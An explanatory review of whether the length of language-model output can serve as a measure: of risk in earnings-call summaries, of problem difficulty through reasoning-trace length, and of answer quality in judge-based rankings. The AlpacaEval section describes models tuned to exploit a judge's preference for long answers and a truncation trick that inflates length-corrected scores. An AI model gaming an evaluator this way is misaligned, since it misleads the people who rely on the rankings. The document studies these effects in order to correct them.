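The second measure, from Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev's *From Transcripts to Insights* (2023), is a company's exposure to political risk, climate risk or risk from AI. GPT-3.5 writes about each risk in an earnings call, and the exposure is the number of words it writes about that risk divided by the number of words in the transcript. If the model writes 120 words about political risk in a 6,000-word call, the exposure is 0.02.

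Each measure has two versions. For the "summary", the researchers prompted the model to use only what was in the transcript and to make no judgments. For the "assessment", they prompted it to judge the risk and give reasons, drawing on its general knowledge. They set the temperature to zero, cut the transcripts into pieces of about 2,000 tokens and told the model to print "NA" if a piece contained nothing relevant. They then deleted every "NA" and counted the remaining words.

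Existing measures of political risk count two-word phrases about politics, such as "economic policy", near the word "risk" or a similar word, so they miss risks that nobody names. On a 2018 call, analysts asked SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, about separating handset sales from phone contracts, which governments were then debating. The phrase count for political risk was zero, but GPT-3.5 identified a possible change in regulation and wrote about it at length.

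This example shows that the model can find a risk that the phrase count misses, but not that the number of words is a good measure of the risk's size. A model might need 100 words to explain an obscure rule that would cost the company little, and only ten to report that a government is about to ban the company's main product.

### The volatility tests

Kim and colleagues tested the measures on 69,969 calls by 4,983 companies from January 2018 to March 2023. A company exposed to more risk should have a more volatile share price, so they compared the measures with two kinds of volatility. Implied volatility is the size of future price swings estimated from option prices. Abnormal volatility compares a share's price swings after the call with those before it. The regressions controlled for company size, industry and quarter.

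The assessments passed this test, although the effects were small. When the political risk assessment was one standard deviation longer, implied volatility was 0.04 standard deviations higher and abnormal volatility 0.06. With tens of thousands of calls, even effects this small are statistically significant. Companies with longer assessments also acted more often in ways that fit the risk. A political risk assessment one standard deviation longer was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point higher chance of lobbying in the next quarter, and an AI risk assessment one standard deviation longer with a 2.4-point higher chance of filing an AI patent.

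The summaries predicted abnormal volatility less well than the assessments. When both versions of political risk were in the same regression, the assessment had the stronger relation to volatility. In one specification, longer summaries were even associated with lower abnormal volatility, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the high correlation between the two versions. In tests on calls from 2022 and 2023, after the model's training data ended, the summaries of political and climate risk no longer had a statistically significant relation to abnormal volatility, though the coefficients stayed positive and about as large as before.

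These results matter for any claim that output length measures the information in a document. The summary is supposed to contain only what the managers and analysts said, but it gives weaker results than the assessment, which includes whatever else the model adds. In one of the paper's examples, the climate summary of a call is "NA" because nobody had mentioned the climate, while the assessment of the same call discusses the company's energy use, electronic waste and probable carbon footprint.

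All these figures are from the October 2023 draft. The same three researchers produced them with the same model as in the withdrawn paper and a similar procedure, so the results need independent replication before other researchers build on them.

### Pieces, stock phrases and "NA"

The model describes each piece of a transcript separately, and Kim and colleagues count the words without removing repetition. Suppose the model uses 60 words to describe a tariff dispute. The dispute adds 60 words to the total if the managers discuss it in one long answer, but it may add 180 if they mention it in the opening speech and again in two answers that fall into different pieces. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that a topic that keeps coming up is probably important, and they note that phrase counts also include every mention.

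That is reasonable, but it makes the ratio depend on where the call is split. A newer model that reads the whole call at once might describe the dispute only once. Its ratios would then tend to be lower, and a researcher could not compare them with those from 2023.

Stock phrases are a bigger problem because the typical ratio is so small. The median for political risk assessments is 0.011, which is about 58 words for a transcript of average length (7,000 tokens, or about 5,250 words). One empty sentence of 25 words, such as a remark that the company operates in a regulated industry and must comply with changing laws, would raise that ratio to about 0.016. If the model wrote that sentence for each of four pieces, those four sentences alone would produce a ratio of 0.019.

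The median for climate risk is 0.001, or about five words, which is too short to describe a risk. Those words may come from answers such as "No climate risks are mentioned", which mean the same as "NA" but stay in the data when a script deletes only "NA".

GPT-3.5 can write about topics missing from a text. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of news articles or conversations and asked for a summary of a related subtopic that none of the documents discussed. The models were supposed to answer "No insights found". On conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o did so up to 44% of the time. The researchers also read more than 700 statements from summaries of topics that the documents did discuss. Many of the errors were generic statements that mostly rephrased the topic.

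The rate in earnings calls was probably lower than 79%. From 2018 to 2021, nearly 60% of the calls had an AI risk of exactly zero, so the model must often have printed "NA" as instructed. But even an occasional false summary matters when the median is 58 words. A researcher could estimate the effect by asking the model about a risk that is certainly absent, such as volcanic eruptions in the calls of a Dutch software company, and counting the words it returns.

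The correlations between the measures also suggest that length reflects something besides risk. A measure of political risk should correlate more strongly with another measure of political risk than with a measure of climate risk. But GPT-3.5's political and climate assessments correlate at 0.48, while its measures correlate at only 0.12 to 0.15 with the phrase counts for the same risks. Some overlap between political and climate risk is natural, because environmental rules are a political risk too, and the correlation between the two assessments falls to 0.35 when calls are compared only within the same quarter.

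Kim and colleagues reply that the texts about the two risks differ in content, with different keywords and an average similarity of only 0.42, where 1 means identical. But if their lengths still rise and fall together, part of the length may be unrelated to the content. One possible cause is that both ratios have the same denominator. A 60-word paragraph counts for 0.02 in a 3,000-word call and 0.01 in a 6,000-word call, so a short call tends to raise both measures at once.

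### Length and the instruction

The two versions of the risk measure also show how much output length depends on the prompt. The assessments were more than twice as long as the summaries, although the model read the same transcripts for both. Part of the difference is real content that came from the model, not the company.

Belem and colleagues also tested two instructions on the same documents, asking first for everything about a subtopic and then only for points that more than one document made. The summaries became shorter, as they should have, but the share of unsupported or irrelevant statements rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. The models had adjusted the length without getting better at choosing what to include.

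In the same study, unsupported statements were more common towards the end of a summary. The last sentences make one summary longer than another, so if they are the least reliable, differences in length will partly reflect how much the model made up.

### Omission and injection

In a summary, leaving out something the document contains is an error of omission, and adding something it does not contain is an error of injection. LeCompte (2026), in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, takes these terms from *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error* (2026), by William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal. That paper examines how both errors affect summaries of earnings calls and of the risk sections in annual reports, using documents from S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2024. It uses four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B.

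The effect on a word count is easy to write down:

length of summary = words for the relevant content − words omitted + words injected

Leaving material out of a summary makes a company look less risky, and adding material that isn't in the document makes it look riskier. A summary that drops a 50-word account of a lawsuit and adds 50 words of general remarks about regulation is as long as an accurate one. A word count can't detect either error, so the researcher has to compare the summary with the document.

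These errors distort results most when they differ between companies. A model's training data probably contains more about famous companies than obscure ones, so the model has more to inject about them. Famous companies would then appear riskier, even if their managers said the same things. Controlling for company size, as Kim and colleagues do, removes only part of this effect, because some large companies are little known. In the assessments, injection is part of the design, since the prompt instructs the model to use its existing knowledge.

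Other evidence suggests that distortion is common. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that, averaged over several models, 26% of summaries changed the sentiment or framing of the original and 10% gave too much weight to its beginning. If a model favours the beginning of its input, splitting a document into pieces also changes what gets left out. A warning in the middle of a report may fall at the start or near the end of a piece, depending on the size of the pieces.

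### Alternatives to counting words

In slides for a finance conference, *Discussion of Kim, Muhn, and Nikolaev (2024)*, Oh (2024) comments on the risk measures. Oh says the biggest hurdle to using language models in economics is turning text into a number, and notes that the length of a summary may miss much of its meaning. Oh also asks why the model's assessments work better than phrase counts. The model may be better at interpreting the transcript, or it may draw on information that is not in the transcript. Unlike a phrase count, which can use only the words of the call, an assessment mixes those words with the model's outside information.

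Oh suggests separating them by printing the results of both methods side by side and by repeating the exercise with models trained only on data up to successive dates. Using such models would also limit look-ahead leakage.

Oh names two other ways to get a number. One is to convert the summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use that list in the regression. An embedding can distinguish a ban from a minor rule even if both descriptions have 40 words. But none of its numbers stands for "political risk", so the researcher has to fit them to an outcome such as volatility. The result may forecast that outcome well without measuring political risk. Any omissions or errors the model introduced in the summary also affect the embedding.

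The other way is to ask the model for a score instead of using length as a proxy. Researchers can then define a high score in the prompt, but different models give different scores. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on thirteen measures, using the same prompts. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity, one of several aspects of corporate culture.

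Averaging the scores of all seven models helped, and for ten of the thirteen measures the average ranked the calls reliably by a common standard. The averaged score for political risk correlated at about 0.3 with the phrase count, roughly twice the figure for GPT-3.5's word counts. This gives some reason to prefer a score to a word count, although the two studies used different calls and models, and the phrase count is itself an imperfect measure.

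Researchers who need a length should calculate it with a script. Boustanifar and Mansouri also asked the models to count the specific details in each call, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. This was the most clearly defined of the thirteen tasks, yet it produced the lowest agreement, with an average correlation of 0.23. The models' word counts for a transcript ranged from a tenth of the true number to three times the true number. In a smaller test with models from September 2026, they ranged from about half the true number to the full number.

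## Reasoning length as a measure of how hard a problem is

A reasoning model's intermediate text, or reasoning trace, is much longer for some problems than for others. If harder problems get longer traces, a researcher could rank exam questions or legal cases by difficulty by counting the tokens in each trace. The count excludes the final answer because its length raises a separate problem when people or models grade it.

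The usual baseline for this proxy is human reaction time, because people generally take longer when a choice involves more options or more information.

### Tokens and seconds across seven tasks

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems. The seven tasks were arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgments about short stories, and ARC visual puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

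The researchers timed how long people took to answer but counted tokens for models, because a model's processing time depends more on the computer than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. They mainly used DeepSeek-R1 and repeated the analysis on five other models with public weights.

Trace length correlated with reaction time. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) cites an average correlation of 0.57 across problems within a task, and a correlation of 0.97 across the averages of the seven tasks. The within-task correlation varied widely. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) quotes a lower figure of 0.27 for relational reasoning.

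The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on seven data points. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both. But sums and grid puzzles differ in more than difficulty, and another difference, such as the amount of material to take in, could produce a similar correlation. Correlations within a task are better evidence because the problems have more in common.

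### Prompt length as a confounder

Even within a task, problems vary in length. People need more time to read a long problem, and a model may write more about it because it has more to restate. Reaction time and trace length would then rise together even if the long problems were no harder.

Arthur measured how closely reaction time follows problem length in abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. The study had 120 participants and 160 problems of 19 to 70 words. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The participant decides whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The correlation between a problem's length and its average reaction time was 0.669.

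Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities agree once a third is held constant. The calculation predicts reaction time from prompt length, predicts trace length from prompt length, and then correlates what the two predictions leave unexplained. The same result comes from this formula, where x is trace length, y is reaction time and z is prompt length:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

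Suppose trace length correlates at 0.5 with both reaction time and prompt length. With Arthur's 0.669 for r_yz, the correlation between reaction time and prompt length, the partial correlation between trace length and reaction time is (0.5 − 0.335) / 0.644, or 0.26, about half the original 0.5. If trace length and reaction time had correlated at 0.33 instead, the partial correlation would be close to zero.

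In the actual data, the partial correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. So trace length contains information about difficulty that problem length does not. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33, and the difference was not statistically significant. There is only weak evidence that reasoning models track human difficulty better than ordinary models on this task.

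Reaction times can include work besides reading. People solving ARC puzzles edit a grid by hand, so a large grid may take longer to fill in even if the rule is obvious.

### Averaging and the human noise ceiling

A single trace, like any single sample of model text, is a noisy measurement. Arthur first used greedy decoding, then ran three models repeatedly at the temperatures their developers recommend and averaged the token counts for each problem. The partial correlation for gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.41 to 0.55, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.23 to 0.32. DeepSeek-R1's rose only slightly. The estimates for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B took 18 or 19 runs to stabilize.

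Arthur attributes the gain to averaging, though the comparison also changed the temperature. More randomness did not help by itself. At a temperature of 2, gpt-oss-20b's correlation fell to 0.22 and had not stabilised after 25 runs.

Reaction times are noisy too, because people get distracted or read at different speeds. If two groups of people disagree about which problems take longest, no model can agree perfectly with both. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given this disagreement. To estimate it, a researcher splits the human responses to each problem into two random halves, averages each half and correlates the averages across problems. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full average is 2r / (1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability.

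Davidson applied this measure to content moderation. In an online experiment, 1,854 Americans each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson controlled the difficulty by varying the slurs in the posts. The choice is easy when one post contains a racist slur and the other contains no slur, but when both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh the topic, the replies and the identity of the user.

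People took 31% longer when the slurs were the same. The models' traces were longer by anything from 51%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 306%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B. Yet for single decisions, trace length hardly predicted reaction time. The correlations became high only after Davidson averaged over decisions of the same kind:

| Decisions grouped by | Number of groups | Average decisions per group | Correlation, range over six models | Noise ceiling |
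|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | – | 1 | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| Slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 6 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 64 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs | 28 | 967 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

A ceiling of 0.43 means that the two halves of the human data correlated at only about 0.10, so a model with a correlation of 0.41 is doing nearly as well as possible. The single decisions have no such ceiling, because only one person judged each pair and the judgments can't be split into halves. Davidson estimates that a predictor using the main effects of everything that varied in the posts would reach about 0.26.

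Averaging alone does not raise the correlation. When Davidson put decisions into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 on average. They rise with meaningful groups because those groups differ in difficulty, while individual quirks cancel out. The result therefore applies to kinds of decisions. Trace length may still be a poor guide to how long someone will spend on a particular pair, even if it identifies which combinations of slurs people find hard.

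The human averages in Arthur's study had a reliability of 0.861, which implies a ceiling of about 0.93 on the correlation. The best model's correlation of 0.55 is well below that, and explains about 35% of the variance that a perfect predictor could explain. Trace length therefore doesn't account for most of what makes some abductive problems slower for people than others.

Some companies also limit how precisely outsiders can measure a trace. OpenAI reported o3's reasoning tokens in blocks of 64, and the model's average in Davidson's study was about 304 tokens, or fewer than five blocks. Two easy problems whose traces differ by 50 tokens may therefore have the same recorded length. This rounding has little effect on an average over hundreds of decisions, but it can create ties when a researcher ranks individual problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided an exact token count but only a summary of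 its reasoning, so counting the visible words would measure the length of the summary.

### Failed attempts run longer

All these comparisons are about which problems get long traces, and they don't explain why attempts at the same problem differ in length. To study this, Wang (2026) reanalysed three of de Varda and colleagues' tasks in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. The main analysis uses H-ARC, a set of 400 ARC puzzles with 4,091 human attempts.

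Across puzzles, Wang found the expected relation, though it was weak. The rank correlation between trace length and human time was between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts, which requires separating the difficulty of a puzzle from the outcome of an attempt. The invented figures below show why:

| Attempts | Easy puzzle | Hard puzzle |
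|---|---|---|
| People, solved | 60 seconds (8 attempts) | 180 seconds (2 attempts) |
| People, failed | 50 seconds (2 attempts) | 150 seconds (8 attempts) |
| Models, solved | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Models, failed | 1,500 tokens | 4,500 tokens |

On each puzzle, the human attempts that succeed take longer than those that fail. Averaging all the attempts across puzzles reverses this, giving 84 seconds for solved attempts and 130 for failed ones, because most of the failures are on the hard puzzle, where every attempt takes longer.

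Item fixed effects remove this problem by giving each puzzle its own baseline in the regression, so that the analysis compares only attempts at the same puzzle. Wang's regression has the form

log(duration) = puzzle baseline + solver baseline + β × solved + γ × solved × model + error

where "solved" is 1 for a correct answer and "model" is 1 if the solver is a model. In the invented data, a solved human attempt takes 1.2 times as long as a failed one, so β is the logarithm of 1.2, or 0.18. A model's solved attempt takes two-thirds as many tokens as a failed one, and the logarithm of two-thirds is −0.41. The interaction γ is the difference between the two, −0.59.

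In the real data, γ was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), so the ratio of solved to failed length was about half as large for models as for people. In separate analyses, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than failed ones. Without the puzzle baselines, people's successful and failed attempts had looked about equally long.

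Part of the human pattern comes from people who stop early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 grid edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people apparently gave up after a short try while others worked for a long time and still failed. Accounting for the number of edits roughly halved the extra time on successful attempts.

Failed traces also had 0.43 more markers such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than successful traces of the same length for the same puzzle and model. Wang calls these markers hedges, but they signal a change of direction more than a weakened claim, so the list differs from the ones researchers usually use to count hedges. On the relational task, failed traces instead contained more repeated phrases.

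The data contain one trace per model and puzzle, so a solved trace and a failed trace for the same puzzle always come from different models. The regression adjusts for each model's usual length, but without repeated runs it cannot establish that any one model writes more when it is about to fail. The four models with the most data also failed 80% to 95% of the puzzles, leaving few successes to compare.

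The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning, with an interaction of −0.41, but less clear for relational reasoning, with an interaction of −0.97. Each model made only five to eight errors on the relational problems, and when Wang analysed the models on their own, their successful traces were longer. *How AI agents search* found a related but weak tendency in systems that look up information, with correct answers having shorter search records in most set-ups.

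A long reasoning trace may come from a hard problem or from an attempt that went wrong on a moderately hard one, which makes token count an ambiguous measure of difficulty. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by recording whether each answer was correct and running several attempts per problem.

### Changing the length on purpose

A correlation between the tokens a model uses and the seconds people take does not show that the model needs the extra tokens on hard problems. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether it needs them by varying the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces on six of the tasks, from no trace to the high effort setting. Accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, which took people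 longer.

Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models learned the pattern from their training data, in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions. A model could reproduce that pattern even if it didn't need the extra text to get the answer. De Varda and colleagues reply that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect important aspects of a problem's complexity.

A ceiling effect may partly explain why accuracy stayed flat. When a model already answers nearly every problem correctly, a longer trace can't improve accuracy much, and Wang left arithmetic out of the reanalysis for this reason. Arthur found that more effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the abductive problems. But a ceiling effect does not explain why removing the trace lowered accuracy so little.

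The training explanation does not easily account for another result. Hu and Wang describe earlier work in which smaller models learned to imitate the traces of reasoning models. The imitators' traces looked similar, but the average correlation between trace length and human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original models. If copying long solutions were enough, the imitators' correlation should have been higher. The original models had also been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, and this may tie length more closely to difficulty.

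Hu and Wang tested whether the correlation changes with reasoning effort by running gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six tasks at low, medium and high settings. Agreement with human times was nearly identical at all three settings, and the correlation between task averages stayed at about 0.89. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes tokens among problems and that the effort setting only limits the total.

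This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average lengths at high and low effort were almost the same. Hu and Wang acknowledge that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the manipulation fails. Their statistical tests for the absence of an effect were also inconclusive.

Other models would provide a stronger test. For GPT-5, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at the minimal setting, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. A correlation that held across such a large change would be much better evidence.

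Hu and Wang also compared easier and harder sums, for example with two numbers or three, and with or without carrying. The harder version had the longer average trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. The test counts any increase, however small, which may explain why the result appears to contradict Vankov and colleagues' finding about one-digit and two-digit sums. The 48 comparisons also include each sum at three effort settings that made almost no difference, so they amount to little more than 16 separate tests. The evidence suggests that models usually use more tokens on harder arithmetic, but that the increase is sometimes much smaller than the increase in the time people take.

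To settle more of this, Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and measuring how often the answer is correct at each budget. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra tokens are useful, even though some long attempts still fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, length beyond that point measures something other than the work the problem requires.

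### What a long trace is evidence of

The dispute is partly about how much to infer from a correlation. Marin Dujmović objected in a 2026 letter that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were reporting a regularity that needs an explanation, not claiming that models and people follow the same steps. Dujmović's objection doesn't undermine the correlations on that narrower reading, but it does rule out using them as evidence that a model reasons as people do.

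Yueqing Hu, the first author of the effort study, objected in another letter that the tokens may help the model produce later text without recording the computation behind the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes experiments on mathematics problems in which 30% to 60% of the steps in a trace had almost no effect on the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can follow human difficulty even if the trace is not a faithful record. That is right for ranking problems, but a researcher who reports that a model "worked twice as hard" because its trace was twice as long is assuming that the tokens measure computation, which is still in doubt.

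Researchers can therefore use trace length to rank problems or, more reliably, kinds of problems, if they average over runs and account for prompt length. Even then, it captures only some types of difficulty. *Critical Thinking* (2025) looked for the reasoning length at which models were most likely to be correct on tasks with a known structure. That length increased with the number of steps a solution required, but not with the number of states the problem could be in. By analogy, a long route through a small maze would need more tokens than a short route through a huge one. A problem that is hard because it needs one unusual idea might not have an unusually long trace.

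For single cases, reasoning length may be more useful as a warning that the model could disagree with people than as an estimate of human effort. In Davidson's study, when a model's trace was among the shortest fifth, it chose the same post as the human participant in 75% to 95% of pairs, depending on the model. Among the longest fifth, agreement fell to between 51% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A moderation team could send cases with long traces to human reviewers, even though the reviewers may not find all of them difficult.

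## Removing length from comparisons of answer quality

Researchers often rank language models by showing a person or a judge model two answers to the same question and recording which one wins. They use a model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, as a proxy for answer quality. Verbosity bias, a preference for the longer answer beyond what its content merits, lets a model climb the ranking by writing more.

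Length can have a large effect on scores in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, whose win rate against itself is 50% by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the baseline's win rate to 64.3% by telling the model to answer with as much detail as possible, and lowered it to 22.9% by telling the model to be concise.

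People also tend to choose longer answers. In votes collected for Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the chosen and rejected summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average.

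None of these figures proves bias, because the longer answer may have been better. A model told to be concise may leave out something the reader needed.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences and then used it to predict the win rate with the length difference set to zero. The regression is

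P(model wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Its input has three terms:

- **Model.** θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline.
- **Length.** ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for much less than the first. The coefficient φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length in this model's comparisons.
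- **Instruction.** γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b allows that difficulty to matter more for some models than for others.

The researchers first estimated γ_x from all the models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at one. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions without the length term:

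100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The length-adjusted score still has the properties of a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if model A scores 60% against model B, then B scores 40% against A.

This example uses invented numbers and instructions. A new model has a strength term of −0.3, so it is slightly weaker than the baseline. The other values are φ = 0.9, s = 150 words and ψ_m − ψ_b = 0.5. The three instructions below have γ_x values of 0.8, 0 and −0.8.

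| Instruction | Extra words | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win rate | With length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email | 300 | 0.87 | 0.4 | 72% | 52% |
| Explain a treaty | 150 | 0.69 | 0 | 60% | 43% |
| Fix some code | 75 | 0.42 | −0.4 | 43% | 33% |
| Average | | | | 58% | 43% |

For the email, the input to the logistic function is −0.3 + 0.87 + 0.4 = 0.97, which gives a predicted win probability of 72%. Without the length term, the input is 0.1 and the probability is 52%. The model appears to beat the baseline overall, but according to the regression, it does so because its answers are longer.

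### What the correction changed

The correction made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate through the prompt, though the effect varied by model. The table gives win rates under three prompts, with the raw rate before each arrow and the length-controlled rate after it.

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
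| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the scores, fell from 25% to 10%. For Mixtral, the effect of the prompt almost disappears. For Claude 2.1, the gap between the concise and verbose prompts shrinks only from 15 points to 12, and much of the relative improvement comes from higher scores.

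Removing length raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07 for the difference). Arena voters like long answers too, so removing length could have lowered the correlation. It may have risen because developers had tuned some models to AlpacaEval's judge, whose bias toward long answers was easier to exploit than people's. The changes in rank fit this explanation. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models trained on preference data, with answers longer than the baseline's, fell eight places.

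A developer can also exploit a length correction by cutting every answer to a few characters except the ones that beat the baseline at about the same length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a win whenever lengths match. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ, which they included in the final method, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

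Two simpler corrections are the length-balanced win rate and the length-normalised win rate. The length-balanced version averages the model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline and its win rate where it wrote less. It had a correlation of 0.95 with the Arena, but the truncation trick raised the win rate by 40.8 points because one of the two groups can be very small. The length-normalised version divides the win rate by a function of the length difference, much as researchers divide a text's log probability by its number of tokens. Its correlation with the Arena was 0.96, and the trick raised the win rate by only 3.6 points, less than it did with the regression.

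### When the extra words are part of the merit

Suppose someone asks for the side effects of a drug. The baseline model lists three and the new model lists five, using 60 more words. A reader may prefer the second answer because it has more of what they asked for. Making the two answers equally long would mean dropping two side effects or padding the shorter list.

A causal diagram helps to separate the possibilities. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second:

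- model → content → verdict
- model → padding → length → verdict
- content → length

In the second path, length is a mediator, a step through which the choice of model affects the verdict. Dubois and colleagues treat length this way and try to estimate the part of the model's effect that doesn't pass through it. The third arrow is a problem because content affects both length and the verdict, which makes it a confounder of the relation between them, and the regression has no direct measure of content. If a model wins more often on questions where its answers have more content, the length coefficient φ captures part of that content's effect, and setting the length term to zero removes that part.

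Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality a judge sees into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability includes correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy. It usually grows with length.

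To test the division, the researchers changed one part while trying to hold the other steady. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times added words but no information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse. When the prompt asked for comprehensive answers, both information mass and win rate rose. The judge's preferences therefore depended on more than word count, and a correction that treats every extra word alike will treat useful details, such as two side effects the shorter answer left out, as filler.

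Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length. Their AdapAlpaca benchmark has baseline answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compares each test answer with a baseline answer in the same range. They also collected human votes. The table shows GPT-4's win rate under three prompts. The last, "quality enhancement", asks for answers that are relevant and logical as well as detailed.

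| Prompt | Human votes, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Human votes, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Under all three prompts, the length-controlled win rate is closer than the raw win rate to the human votes at matched lengths. Those votes are a fairer baseline than the human votes in the second column, which include people's own preference for length, the effect that length control is supposed to remove. Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because the length-controlled rate differs from the second-column votes by up to 24 points, while the raw rate stays within about five.

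The last row is still a problem for the regression. People preferred the "quality enhancement" answers to baseline answers of similar length by 58.9% to 41.1%, but the length-controlled rate puts the "quality enhancement" answers slightly below the baseline. The correction seems to have removed a real quality advantage from the score. Matching lengths avoids this, but the researcher has to generate new baseline answers, and forcing an answer into a word range can change its quality.

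### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

The problem is worse when the researcher wants to rank individual answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies the usual approach, which adds a length bonus to the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, every answer has a quality θ, and the probability that A beats B is logistic(θ_A − θ_B). With the bonus, the judge responds to an apparent quality of θ + c × x, where c is the size of the bonus and x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one.

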